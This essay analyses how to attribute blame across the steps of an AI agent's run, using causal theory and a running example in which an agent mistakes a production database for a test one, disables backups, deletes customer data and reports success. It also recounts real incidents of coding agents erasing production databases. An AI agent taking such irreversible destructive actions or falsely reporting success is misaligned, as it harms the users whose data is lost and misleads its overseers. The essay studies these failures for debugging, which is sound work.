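# Attributing responsibility across the steps of an agent's trajectory

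## What it means to blame a step in an agent's run

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by repeatedly running a command or calling a tool, reading the result, and choosing what to do next, sometimes for hundreds of steps. When a run ends badly, engineers want to know which step went wrong. Researchers call the search for that step failure attribution. Their work draws on older studies of causation in philosophy, law and computer science, which also deal with cases where an early act makes possible a bad outcome that a later act directly causes.

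Suppose an agent's task is to clear a test database. At step 1 it reads the configuration file. At step 2 it wrongly concludes that the production database, which holds the customers' live data, is the test one. At step 3 it turns off the backups, at step 4 it deletes the data, and at step 5 it reports success. The company could have restored everything if the backups had been running. We will call this the database example.

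There is a good case for blaming step 2, where the agent wrongly concluded that the database was a throwaway. Turning off backups and deleting the contents is a sensible way to treat a throwaway database, so the later steps followed from that conclusion. If the agent had identified the database correctly, it would have run the same steps on the right one and done no harm. But there is also a good case for blaming step 4, the deletion. After step 2, the log contained a false sentence but no data had been lost, and the agent could still have listed the tables, noticed the customer records and stopped. The deletion destroyed the data, and one would expect a check before a command that nobody can undo.

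*AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (Jacobs, 2026) describes how a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a storage volume. The agent guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment, where developers test changes. Instead, a single call erased the production database and its backups, which were on the same volume. The founder blamed the cloud provider's interface, which did not require confirmation, more than the agent's guess. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) relays a developer's account of another case, in which an agent gave a migration tool the production database to use as a "shadow" database. The tool empties shadow databases before use, so all 22 tables were wiped. The agent misidentified the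 database and destroyed it in the same command, which leaves little blame to divide between steps. Which step to blame becomes a matter of dispute when several steps separate the mistake from the damage.

### The run as a structural causal model

The trajectory, or run, is the ordered record of the agent's actions and observations from the start of the task to its outcome. A step is one action and the observation that follows it. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) counts the agent's written reasoning as part of a step. This matters here because step 2 changes nothing in the outside world. It only adds a false sentence to the history, which is everything that has happened in the run so far, and the later steps build on that sentence. The policy is the rule by which the agent picks its next action from what it has seen. A language model's policy is usually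 random, so the same history can lead to different actions.

The agent also sees only part of the state of the world. For example, it doesn't directly see which database holds the customers' data. It sees a configuration file, which may be clear, ambiguous or out of date. Theorists call this partial observation, and the standard model of acting under it is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, plus chance.

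A POMDP gives the probability of each next state. That is not enough to work out what *this* run would have become had step 2 gone differently. Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, showed that one can always rewrite a POMDP, together with a policy, as a structural causal model: a set of equations in which each variable is a function of earlier variables and a noise term of its own. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, extended this to several agents. For a single agent their equations reduce to

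$$S_t = g_S(S_{t-1}, A_{t-1}, U_{S_t}), \qquad O_t = g_O(S_t, U_{O_t}),$$
$$I_t = g_I(I_{t-1}, A_{t-1}, O_t, U_{I_t}), \qquad A_t = g_A(I_t, U_{A_t}).$$

Here $S_t$ is the state, $O_t$ the observation and $A_t$ the action at time $t$. $I_t$ is the information state, which is whatever the agent's choice depends on (for a language model, roughly the text in front of it). The $U$ terms are independent noise and the only source of randomness. For example, if a command works 99% of the time, its noise term can be a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, with the command failing when the number exceeds 0.99. Once the noise values are fixed, the equations determine the whole run.

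To change one action, we first infer from the actual run what the noise was, or how likely each value of it is. We then replace the equation for the chosen action with a fixed value, such as "this is the production database" at step 2, and leave the other equations alone. Finally, we recompute everything downstream with the same noise. Buesing and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, who took one of two job offers and now wonders about the other. She imagines the actual second company, using what she has since learned about it, rather than a random employer. Likewise, the altered database example keeps the same configuration file, server and customers. We must also assume how the agent acts after the correction, which is called the continuation policy, and the answer can depend on this assumption.

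However, the method can't always determine what would have happened under a different choice. Suppose the company tries to recover its data with a tool that works half the time, and the tool fails. We want to know whether a second tool, which also works half the time, would have worked on that occasion. It would have failed if both tools fail under the same hidden condition, but worked if each tool fails exactly when the other works. Both models give each tool a 50% success rate, so no number of separate trials of the two tools could tell the models apart. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, proposed a class of models in which the outcome stays as it was unless the change made some other outcome relatively more likely. Under that rule, the second tool would have failed too. The rule is only a convention, though a reasonable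 one, and *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) points out that the underlying ambiguity affects categorical counterfactuals in general. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, computing lower and upper bounds across a set of candidate models. In the database example, the ambiguity matters little for the environment, since a delete command reliably deletes, but it matters more for the agent's own choices.

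The choice of variables can cause larger errors than the choice of noise. If the equations contain only the agent's steps, only those steps can be identified as causes. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026) tested this on simulated financial agents with planted infrastructure faults. A baseline that could name only agent steps misattributed every infrastructure failure, attributing $114,383.40 of losses to the agents' decisions, and repairing the steps it named recovered none of the money. A similar problem arose unintentionally in Who&When, a public benchmark of failed runs in which human annotators marked the responsible agent and step. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, scanned its 58 hand-crafted runs and found 25 in which a content filter crashed the coordinating agent and the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. In 21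 of the 25, the annotators had blamed a different agent.

### Cause, responsibility and blame

A but-for cause is an action without which the outcome would not have occurred. Triantafyllou and colleagues require that the action and the outcome both happened, and that replacing the action with some alternative and recomputing everything after it prevents the outcome. If the candidate cause is a set of actions, no smaller subset may meet these conditions.

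Suppose the outcome is the permanent loss of the customers' data. Step 4 passes the but-for test, since without the deletion there is no loss. Step 2 passes if the agent would otherwise have gone on to the right database. Step 3 also passes, because the backups would have saved the data, but it fails if the outcome is only that the agent deleted the data. Even step 1 may pass, because an agent that hadn't read the file might have asked its user which database to clear. Only step 5 clearly fails, because it came after the loss. The test is therefore easy to pass, and *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) acknowledges that in real systems, too, several steps in a failed run can meet the counterfactual criterion.

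In other cases the but-for test is too strict. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so Suzy's throw isn't a but-for cause, yet plainly she broke it. Philosophers therefore look for a wider notion, the actual cause, which is an event that caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion, whether or not it passes the but-for test. (A general claim such as "misread configuration files cause data loss" isn't about a particular occasion.) Halpern's definition lets us hold other facts at their actual values while testing a candidate cause. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw counts as a cause.

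Halpern also proves that a single but-for cause is always an actual cause under this definition and its two earlier versions. So a better definition in this family cannot remove step 2 or step 4 from the list of causes. People can agree on all the causes and still disagree about whether to blame these steps.

As a technical term, responsibility is the degree to which an action caused the outcome. *Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, defines it as $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the action. In an election won 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote matters, so each winning voter has responsibility 1/6. At 6–5, each winning voter has responsibility 1. In the database example, steps 2, 3 and 4 each have responsibility 1 because the outcome already depends on each of them. These degrees need not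 add up to 1, because they are not shares of a whole.

Blame also depends on what the agent knew or should have known. Chockler and Halpern define it as the expected degree of responsibility, given the agent's beliefs before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has blame 1/10. To use invented numbers for the agent's run, suppose the configuration file left a 40% chance that the database was the production one, and that by step 4 the agent treated its own conclusion that it wasn't as 99% certain. Then the blame for the loss is about 0.4 at step 2 and 0.01 at step 4.

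That seems to favour step 2, but only if one accepts the agent's confidence as reasonable. Chockler and Halpern note that in legal arguments, what a doctor should have known about a drug may matter more than what he did know. Similarly, an agent about to delete a database arguably should not have been 99% sure on the basis of one unverified sentence. If it should still have been only 40% sure, the two steps are equally to blame. Chockler and Halpern also say that their definitions leave out intentions and the alternatives open to the agent, so blame in this sense is not moral responsibility.

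### Three questions in one

"Which step is to blame?" can mean at least three things: which step caused the failure, which step was a fault given what the agent knew or should have known, or which step is best to repair. These questions can have different answers. If a careless employee in our example had labelled the production database "test" in the configuration file, step 2 would still have caused the loss, but it would not have been much of a fault, since the agent read the file correctly. The best repair would be to correct the file or add a check before step 4.

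Methods for finding the responsible step tend to merge these questions. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) prompts a language model to name the single step that was the root cause and without which the run could have succeeded, and to prefer the first step at which the agent had enough information to do better. These criteria concern cause, repair and fault respectively, but the model can name only one step. *HPFA* (2026) defines the root cause as the earliest step whose replacement could yield a successful outcome. Taken literally, this could select step 1 of the database example, because the agent might have asked the user instead of reading the file, even though nobody thinks reading the file was a mistake. In *CausalFlow* (2026), a step scores 1 if at least one proposed replacement, followed by re-running the later steps, turns failure into success, so steps 2 and 4 could both score 1.

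When several steps qualify, a tie-breaking rule determines which one to blame. *HPFA* takes the earliest. *DeFA* (2026) has a language model check whether a correct alternative was feasible at each step and whether it would have rescued the run. The model then assesses how directly each remaining step explains the failure. In the paper's worked example, one agent fetches a table of film rankings at step 12, a second agent draws a comparison from that table at step 16, and the count based on the comparison appears at step 19. *DeFA* blames step 16, which matches the human label. Neither rule is wrong, but favoring early steps and favoring direct explanations will lead to different answers in cases like the database example, and the causal facts don't determine which rule to use.

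People can apply one rule consistently. In *TrajAudit* (2026), annotators looked for the earliest decisive error in coding runs and reached a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.78. *TrajAudit* also corrected the annotated steps and let the agent continue from there. It interprets a successful rerun as evidence that the step lay on a causal path to the failure, but not that it was the only cause.

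Wang and colleagues measured how often two of these answers differ. For 88 failed Who&When runs, they compared the labelled step, whose correction would have avoided the failure, with the origin, the earliest point at which the run's state went wrong in a way that led to the failure. The two coincided in 40 runs. The origin came earlier in 37, usually because a plan or fact sheet already contained the wrong assumption and the labelled step acted on it, much as step 4 acts on step 2. In the remaining 11 it came later, mostly because the agents had repaired the labelled error and a different one caused the failure. A language model located the origins and there is no human agreement figure, so the exact counts should be treated with some caution.

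Blaming the step where the trouble became visible is a tempting mistake. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says this "confuses detection with cause" and describes a case in which one worker makes a planning error, a second acts reasonably on the corrupted result, and a third exposes the defect by running a check.

Knowing where an error entered a run doesn't always help with repairing it. Wang and colleagues judged from the logs, without re-running the agents, that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error's origin would have been enough in 35 of 95 failed runs. They judged that in 56 the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. Finding a repair can also take far fewer replays than dividing responsibility among all the steps. In *CausalLoss-Fin*, searching for the smallest sufficient repair recovered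 all of the recoverable loss with 2.3 replays per episode, while dividing the loss among all the messages took 280.1. For the database example, the best repair is probably a confirmation before any deletion, since it would also catch misidentifications that arise in other ways. That check can go at step 4 even if the agent's mistake was at step 2.

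## When one of the agent's actions preempts another

Steps 2, 3 and 4 of the database example each pass the but-for test. In other runs no single action passes it, even though the agent clearly did the damage. Suppose an agent schedules a job to wipe a table of customer records at midnight, then wipes the table directly at 23:00. It should have done neither, and by morning the records are gone.

In one version of this case, the job still runs at midnight but has nothing left to delete. This is preemption, because the manual wipe causes an outcome that a backup event, the midnight job, would otherwise have caused. It is late preemption, because only the outcome itself stops the backup from working. It would be early preemption if the agent wiped the table with a script that canceled the midnight job before deleting the records, because the backup could no longer run by the time the loss occurred.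 It would be overdetermination if there were no manual wipe and the agent, forgetting that it had already scheduled the job, scheduled a second one that ran at the same moment as the first.

The outcome here is that the records are gone by morning. In both preemption versions, the job would have deleted them at midnight if the agent had not done so by hand. If the agent had never scheduled the job, the manual wipe would still have deleted them, assuming for now that the agent would have typed the same command. In the version with two jobs, either job would have deleted the records without the other. So no single action counts as a cause under the but-for test in any version. The records would have survived if the agent had taken neither action, but blaming the pair misses that, in the preemption versions, the manual wipe destroyed the records and the job did nothing.

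The philosopher David Lewis treated that difference as a test for any theory of causation. In *Causation As Influence* (Lewis, 2000), he sets overdetermination aside because it's unclear whether to call each event a cause or only the combination. In cases of preemption, we have a clear opinion about which event was the cause, and he thinks a theory has to agree with it.

### Causal chains and influence

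*Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason* (Hitchcock, 2007) explains how Lewis's first theory, from 1973, uses chains of events to handle early preemption. We look for an event between the act and the outcome that depends on the act and that the outcome depends on. In the early version of our case, the script's delete command is such an event. It would not have run if the agent hadn't started the script. If it had failed, the records would have survived, because the script had already cancelled the job. (We imagine only that the command fails. We don't reason backwards that the agent must never have started the script, in which case the job would not have been cancelled.) Lewis took causation to be transitive, meaning that if one event causes a second and the second causes a third, the first causes the third. So on his theory, starting the script caused the loss.

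This doesn't work for late preemption. If any part of the manual wipe had failed, the job would still have run at midnight and deleted the records, so the loss doesn't depend on any event in the chain. *Frankfurt style counterexamples to influence theory of causation* (Jovanović, 2025) names late preemption as the problem that made Lewis abandon his 1973 theory.

Treating causation as transitive also creates problems. Suppose an agent breaks a configuration file, notices the error, rewrites the file correctly and completes its task. Breaking the file caused the rewrite, and the rewrite caused the success, but few people would say that breaking the file caused the success. Hitchcock gives a similar case in which an assassin's poison prompts a bodyguard to add an antidote, and most people deny that the poisoning caused the victim to survive. Lewis accepts the odd conclusion, with some ambivalence,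 because he thinks historians trace causes this way. A tool that blamed every step connected to the failure by a causal chain would lead to the same kind of conclusion.

For late preemption, Lewis credits the philosopher L. A. Paul with the test of whether the outcome would have happened later, or not at all, without the candidate cause. The manual wipe at 23:00 counts as a cause because it brought the loss forward by an hour, whereas scheduling the midnight job didn't affect when the loss happened. Lewis thinks this is better than treating a wipe at 23:00 and a wipe at midnight as different events, which would also make the actual wipe depend on the agent's command. He accepts that such distinctions are sometimes right. Ned Kelly would have died eventually without being hanged, but he would have died a different death. However, we ordinarily allow that the same event might have happened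 a little later, and we can't drop that assumption just when we need a cause.

Lewis generalised this idea into influence. One event influences another if a substantial range of "not-too-distant" alterations of the first would have led to alterations of the second, at least some of which differ from each other. An alteration can change whether, when or how an event happens. According to Noordhof's *In defence of influence?*, C causes E on this theory if and only if C stands in the "ancestral" of influence to E, meaning that a chain of one or more influences leads from C to E.

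If the agent had typed its command at 22:50, the records would have disappeared then. If it had deleted only last year's records, the others would have lasted until midnight. Moving the scheduled job to 00:10 or limiting it to last year's records would have changed nothing. Judged by these alterations, the manual wipe influenced the loss and the schedule didn't. But if the job had been moved to 22:30, it would have run first and the records would have disappeared earlier. To exclude the schedule, Lewis has to count that alteration as too distant, and he admits that our sense of which alterations are relevant can vary with our mood.

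Influence does cover trumping, a kind of preemption in which nothing interrupts the backup. Lewis's example is a major and a sergeant who both shout "Advance!" to soldiers who always obey the higher rank. Similarly, an agent might write the same harmful setting into two configuration files, one of which overrides the other. Only changing the setting in the overriding file would change what the system does, so that setting is the cause.

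The theory also counts many events as causes that we normally wouldn't. If poison works more slowly on a full stomach, the victim's dinner influences the death. If heavy traffic delayed the deletion by two seconds, the traffic influences the loss. Lewis replies that influence comes in degrees and that we can ignore tiny amounts. According to Noordhof, Jonathan Schaffer argued in 2001 that the theory's conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for causation, though Noordhof finds important parts of the argument defective. Jovanović prefers a counterexample by Ned Hall, in which there isn't even influence from one step to the next.

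### The modified Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern's definition, introduced above with the two rock throwers, can separate the manual wipe from the schedule without saying anything about when the records disappeared. It is called the modified definition because it revises two that he wrote with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Given a set of equations with the noise fixed, an action or set of actions is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

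- **AC1:** The actions and the outcome both happened.
- **AC2:** There is some set of other variables (possibly empty) such that, if we hold them at their actual values and change the actions, the outcome doesn't happen.
- **AC3:** No smaller subset of the actions meets AC1 and AC2.

AC3 removes irrelevant additions. Without it, Halpern notes, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then so did dropping the cigarette and sneezing. AC2 does most of the work. If $X$ stands for the candidate actions, $W$ for the variables we hold fixed, $w$ for their actual values and $\varphi$ for the outcome, it requires some alternative $x'$ such that

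$$[X \leftarrow x',\; W \leftarrow w]\,\neg\varphi.$$

For the late version, let $S=1$ if the agent schedules the job, $M=1$ if it wipes the table by hand, $F=1$ if the job finds the table present at midnight, and $L=1$ if the records are gone by morning. The equations are

$$F = S \wedge \neg M, \qquad L = M \vee F.$$

The job finds the table only if the agent scheduled the job and didn't wipe the table first. The records are lost if the agent wipes the table by hand or if the job finds it. In the actual run, $S=1$, $M=1$, $F=0$ and $L=1$.

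The manual wipe and the loss both happened, so AC1 holds. For AC2, we hold $F$ at its actual value of 0 and change $M$ to 0. Then $L = 0 \vee 0 = 0$, so the records survive and AC2 holds. AC3 holds because a single action has no smaller part to test. The manual wipe is therefore a cause of the loss.

The schedule also meets AC1. But if we change $S$ to 0, $M$ is still 1 and so $L$ is still 1. Holding $F$ at 0 or $M$ at 1 doesn't change that, so AC2 fails. The schedule and the manual wipe together meet AC2, but the manual wipe meets it alone, so the pair fails AC3 and the schedule isn't part of a cause.

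The two earlier definitions also let us consider circumstances that never occurred, such as the agent not having scheduled the job, so they needed extra conditions to prevent wrong results. Halpern describes a case in which A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C shoots the prisoner with another gun. The first definition counted A's loading the gun as a cause of the death. Similarly, an agent might write a destructive script, never run it, and then delete the data by hand. The modified definition correctly doesn't count writing the script as a cause of the data loss.

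The same equations describe early preemption, except that $F=1$ now means that the job runs at midnight. We hold fixed that the job didn't run, and the manual wipe again counts as the only cause.

With two simultaneous jobs, the equation is $L = J_1 \vee J_2$, and there is no third fact to hold fixed. Under the modified definition, neither job alone is a cause, but the pair is, and each job is "part of a cause". Halpern says that what we call causes in ordinary language often correspond to such parts. Under the earlier definitions, each job is a cause by itself. On Chockler and Halpern's scale, each job has responsibility 1/2.

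Applying the definition to a long run could take a lot of computation. With $n$ other variables, there are $2^n$ sets of them that we could hold fixed. Halpern proves that checking a single action is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

### How much depends on the variables

Whether the schedule counts as part of a cause depends on whether the model includes $F$. Without $F$, the equation is $L = S \vee M$, which has the same form as the equation for two simultaneous jobs. The schedule then counts as part of a cause, even though the scheduled job deleted nothing.

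Adding variables can also break a real tie. In Halpern's example, lightning and an arsonist's match each suffice to burn down a forest. If we add variables for "lightning only", "match only" and "both", the lightning and the match each become a cause rather than part of one. If we add only "match only", the lightning becomes the sole cause. Likewise, someone modelling the two jobs could make either one the sole cause by adding a variable for the other firing alone. Halpern sees this sensitivity as a feature because the choice of variables reflects what we care about. It would be less welcome in an automated report on an agent's failure, whose readers might never see the list of variables.

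Hitchcock is stricter about which variables to allow. Different variables should stand for distinct events, and the model should imply only true claims about what would have happened. "The second job fired alone" looks doubtful under the first requirement, since it isn't a separate event from the firing of the jobs. "The job found the table present" seems better, because finding a table happens at midnight and can leave its own line in a log. Even so, Hitchcock says choosing a suitable model is "more a matter of art than science".

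Hitchcock raises two objections to variables like $F$, using the example of a victim who drinks a fast poison and a slow one, though he considers neither decisive. First, we can tell which poison killed the victim without knowing what bodily process the slow one would have triggered, so it's implausible that our judgment relies on that process. This objection is weaker for a computer job, where we know how the backup works. Second, a process can fail to occur for different reasons. $F=0$ might mean that the job never ran, or that it ran after the table had gone. When we remove the manual wipe and hold $F$ at 0, we imagine that the job somehow misses a table that is there. But perhaps we should imagine that the table went missing in some other way, in which case the records would still be lost.

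Attempts to add a notion of normality raise similar doubts. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), Halpern argued that structural equations alone can't capture causation and combined them with a theory of defaults. Later versions ignore imagined situations that are less normal than the actual one. A working job that misses an existing table seems less normal than what happened, so this rule could stop the manual wipe from counting as a cause. To avoid that, we would have to treat a failed job as normal.

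### How much depends on dating the outcome

If we define the outcome as the records being gone at 23:30, the manual wipe passes the but-for test and the schedule fails it. The puzzle arises only if we define the outcome as the records being gone by morning.

The right date for the outcome depends on why the loss matters. Suppose the company copies the table to another server every night at 23:30. The midnight job would have left that night's copy intact, but the manual wipe destroyed the day's new records before they were copied, so it is a but-for cause of their permanent loss. If there is no copy and nobody uses the table overnight, keeping it for another hour would have made no difference, and dating the outcome to 23:00 makes the manual wipe look more consequential than it was. Dating also can't separate two jobs that run at the same moment, and a very precise date makes the traffic that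 delayed the deletion by two seconds count as a cause again.

Hitchcock uses two dated outcomes instead of a variable for the backup process. In our case, let $D_1=1$ if the records are gone at 23:30 and $D_2=1$ if they are gone by morning. The equations are $D_1 = M$ and $D_2 = S \vee D_1$. He then gives each variable a default value, the value we would expect if nothing intervened. Records that exist at 23:30 should still exist in the morning, and records that are gone should stay gone, so the default for $D_2$ is the value of $D_1$.

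He considers the set of variables on the paths from a candidate cause to an outcome. He calls this set self-contained if each later variable takes its default value whenever the variables in the set that feed into it take theirs. He proposes that our judgments of causation follow the but-for test when the set is self-contained. The set for the schedule contains only $S$ and $D_2$. The records are already gone at 23:30, so the default is that they are gone in the morning, and they are gone then whatever the value of $S$. The set is therefore self-contained and the outcome doesn't depend on $S$, so the schedule isn't a cause.

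The set for the manual wipe is $M$, $D_1$ and $D_2$, and it isn't self-contained. If the records had existed at 23:30, the job would have deleted them by morning, which is a departure from the default. Hitchcock's rule doesn't settle this case, so he falls back on more permissive accounts that let us suppose the backup cause, the job, is absent. The loss then depends on the manual wipe. He reaches the same verdict as the modified definition without using $F$. This agreement makes the verdict on the late version fairly secure, provided that the model includes either what the job found or when the records disappeared.

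### "I would have done it anyway"

So far the backup has been a job that runs by itself. Suppose instead that the agent schedules nothing, but would have decided to wipe the table at midnight if it hadn't wiped it at 23:00. Does this excuse the wipe at 23:00?

One argument for the excuse is that the earlier wipe made almost no difference, because blocking it would have saved the records for only an hour. The problem is a policy that leads to a wipe sooner or later, and it seems arbitrary to blame the particular moment when the agent acted.

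Another argument is against the method. To show that the earlier wipe was a cause, we hold fixed that the agent didn't wipe the table at midnight, so we have to imagine an agent that refrains twice, which isn't how this agent behaves. Holding an agent's later actions fixed can mislead us. Suppose an agent takes a snapshot of a table before a risky migration that it would never attempt without one. The migration corrupts the table, and the agent restores it. If we hold the migration fixed and remove the snapshot, the data is lost, so the snapshot counts as a cause of the data's survival. But without the snapshot, the data would never have been in danger. Hitchcock discusses a case with this structure, in which an accomplice poisons a drink only because a bodyguard has already added the antidote, and finds that people disagree about whether the antidote saved the victim. Halpern thinks that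 intuitively it didn't, and would rule it out as a cause because an accomplice who adds the poison without the antidote contradicts the story.

But a person isn't usually excused because a backup would have produced the same behaviour. Lewis discusses Harry Frankfurt's example of a neuroscientist who wants Jones to act in a certain way and would take control of his brain if he were about to do otherwise. Jones does what she wants on his own, so she never intervenes. Lewis concludes that Jones is responsible for his action, although the same behaviour would have occurred anyway. The backup in that example is another person, so it doesn't directly settle the case where the backup is part of the agent's own policy. Still, it's hard to see why an internal backup should excuse more than an external one.

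If we accept the excuse, no action is responsible for the loss either. The possibility of a midnight wipe excuses the one at 23:00, and the midnight wipe can't be responsible because it never happened. The excuse would also be strongest for an agent that would destroy the table at every opportunity.

In practice, it is also usually too strong to say that the records would have been lost anyway. If the agent would have wiped the table at midnight in, say, 70% of possible continuations, the wipe at 23:00 raised the chance of losing the records from 70% to 100%. Even in the scheduled-job case, the agent or a supervisor had an hour to cancel the job, and the manual wipe removed that opportunity.

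I think the excuse fails as a claim about causation, because the agent's action at 23:00 destroyed the records. But it's a good reason to fix more than that step, because an engineer who blocks the command at 23:00 and leaves the policy alone will still lose the table at midnight.

### A second fatal error

Suppose the agent wipes the table at 23:00, forgets, and runs the same command again at 23:20. Like the midnight job in the late version, the second command runs when there is nothing left to delete. As Hitchcock says about the second poison, "you just can't kill someone who is already dead!" But if the second command also deletes the only backup, it causes the loss to be permanent, which wasn't certain after the first command.

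Things are different when failure is certain but hasn't happened yet. Suppose an agent has to save a sales report in a shared folder by 09:00. At step 10 it destroys the only copy of the sales figures, so it can no longer write a correct report. At step 20 it saves a report of invented figures in the wrong folder. At 09:00 a checking program finds no report in the shared folder and records a failure without reading any figures.

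The equations have the same form as those for the late version, but here the *later* error preempts the earlier one. If we hold fixed that the checker never found bad figures, but change step 20 so that the report goes in the right folder, the checker records no failure. So step 20 is a cause of the recorded failure. Step 10 isn't, because the report would have been missing from the folder even if the figures had been intact. If we instead define failure as the lack of a correct report in the shared folder, each error is enough by itself, and the failure is overdetermined.

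The checker recorded this failure because the file was missing, and the file was missing because of step 20. One can object that the agent already had no way to succeed by step 20, so it's strange to say that step 20 caused it to fail. I think this objection is right that the agent lost its chance of success at step 10, but it doesn't show that step 20 caused nothing.

A later error can also add to damage that was already enough to cause the harm. In an example from Halpern, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, both companies are but-for causes. If 50 is enough, only the two together are a cause under the modified definition. If it takes 80, company A is the only cause. Halpern observes that the law would typically count company B as a contributing cause here too, and he suggests using degrees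 of blame, which take into account that B may not have known how much A would dump. By the same reasoning, if the agent that repeats its delete command at 23:20 thought the records were probably still there, it is to blame for the second command even though the command destroyed nothing.

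## What the agent is assumed to do after the changed step

Saying that an agent "would have done it anyway" assumes something about how it would have behaved in a run that never took place. Replaying a run requires a similar assumption. A replay restores the state before a step, changes or resamples that step, and lets the agent continue, so it needs a continuation policy, which is an assumption about how the agent acts from there.

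There are four main options. We can hold the later actions as they were, so that the agent issues the same commands as in the actual run. We can run the same policy on, so that the agent reads the changed history and chooses again. We can assume an ideal continuation, in which the agent does everything right from then on, or a worst-case continuation, in which it does everything wrong. (Some game-theoretic accounts of responsibility have optimistic and pessimistic versions for the same reason.)

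If we correct step 2 of the database example so that the agent writes "this is the production database", but keep the later actions as they were, the agent still turns off the backups and deletes the production data, contradicting what it has just written. Changing step 4, the deletion, does save the data, so step 4 is the step responsible. Step 3 is also responsible if the outcome is permanent loss. This result depends on holding the literal commands fixed. If we describe step 4 as "delete whichever database step 2 identified as the test one", correcting step 2 does save the data.

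Now suppose the agent's own policy chooses the later steps. With invented numbers, the agent would finish safely in 90% of continuations from just before step 2. After it writes the false sentence at step 2, it finishes safely in only 10%, the cases where it happens to list the tables before deleting anything. Turning off the backups leaves that figure at about 10%, because the agent would nearly always have turned them off anyway. The deletion at step 4 reduces it to zero. Step 2 therefore accounts for 80 of the 90 percentage points lost, and step 4 for the other 10.

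With an ideal continuation, success stays possible until step 4. A perfect agent that took over after step 2 would list the tables and find the customer records. If it took over after step 3, it would also turn the backups on again. After step 4, it could no longer succeed. So the deletion is to blame again, this time because every earlier step was recoverable.

An ideal continuation is easy to misuse when testing a repair. If a perfect agent takes over after we correct step 2, the run succeeds, but it would also have succeeded with the false sentence still in place. A replay that gives the agent extra help therefore needs a placebo control that gives the same help without the correction.

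We learn little here by assuming a worst-case continuation, because an agent with permission to delete the production database could do so at any point. This assumption is more useful in security. If the agent couldn't delete anything until it obtained administrator rights at step 6, then step 6 made a disaster possible.

Holding later actions fixed can give a very different result from letting the agent respond. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) simulated a clinician and an AI assistant who fail to save a patient with sepsis. If the clinician had overridden the assistant at step 10 and given vasopressors instead of mechanical ventilation, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success. They attribute 45.6% of this effect to how the clinician and the assistant would have responded, and 54.4%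 to the change in the patient's condition. The second share isn't simply the effect of the override with all later actions held at their actual values, since that effect doesn't always equal the remainder of the total. In the database example, the whole effect of correcting step 2 comes through the agent's later actions.

### When the agent would have known something different

Holding step 4 fixed seems artificial, since the agent deleted the database only because it mistook it for the test database. Triantafyllou and colleagues give an example with the same problem. A bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine. An assassin watches the bodyguard and poisons whichever drink has no antidote. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies.

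Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because if we hold fixed that the assassin poisoned the wine and move the antidote to the wine, the victim survives. But the assassin poisoned the wine only because the antidote was in the water, and would otherwise have poisoned the water. Adding a notion of normality to the definition doesn't help, because if we treat a world with the antidote and poison in the same drink as less normal than the actual one, nothing counts as a cause of the death, not even the poisoning.

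Another of their examples resembles the agent that wiped a table at 23:00 but would otherwise have wiped it at midnight. An assassin poisons some water, and would have poisoned it one step later if it had still been clean. The smallest set of actions that passes the but-for test oddly combines poisoning the water at the first opportunity with *not* poisoning it at the second. Triantafyllou and colleagues object that the assassin held back the second time because the water was already poisoned. Without the first poisoning he would have faced a different situation, so holding back shouldn't be part of the cause.

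They propose a condition called counterfactual eligibility. An action can be part of a cause only if the agent's information state when choosing it would have been the same in the altered run. Suppose we change the candidate actions $A$ to $a'$ and set some background actions $W$ to $w'$. Then every action $A_t$ in the cause must satisfy

$$[A \leftarrow a',\; W \leftarrow w']\,(I_t = i_t),$$

where $i_t$ is the agent's actual information state at time $t$.

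Their own definition of a cause starts with a set of actions that passes the but-for test and divides it in two. Actions the agent would have chosen in the same information state form the cause, and the others become background conditions. In the table example, the wipe at 23:00 is the cause, and not wiping the table at midnight is a background condition. In the wine example, only the poisoning is a cause. In the database example, steps 2, 3 and 4 each pass the but-for test alone, so the information-state condition doesn't help us choose among them.

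Triantafyllou and colleagues measured how often older definitions broke this condition in a team version of Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid cards from their hands for a prize card each round. Two agents played against two opponents, all following simple rules, and the outcome to explain was the agents' failure to win. Playing a different card early leaves an agent with a different hand later, which changes its information state. The researchers analysed 50 games for each hand size from four to eight cards. In half of the six-card games, the modified Halpern-Pearl definition wrongly included at least 2 of the agents' 12 actions in causes, and the but-for test wrongly included at least 3, judged by the researchers' own condition. They didn't compare the results with human judgements.

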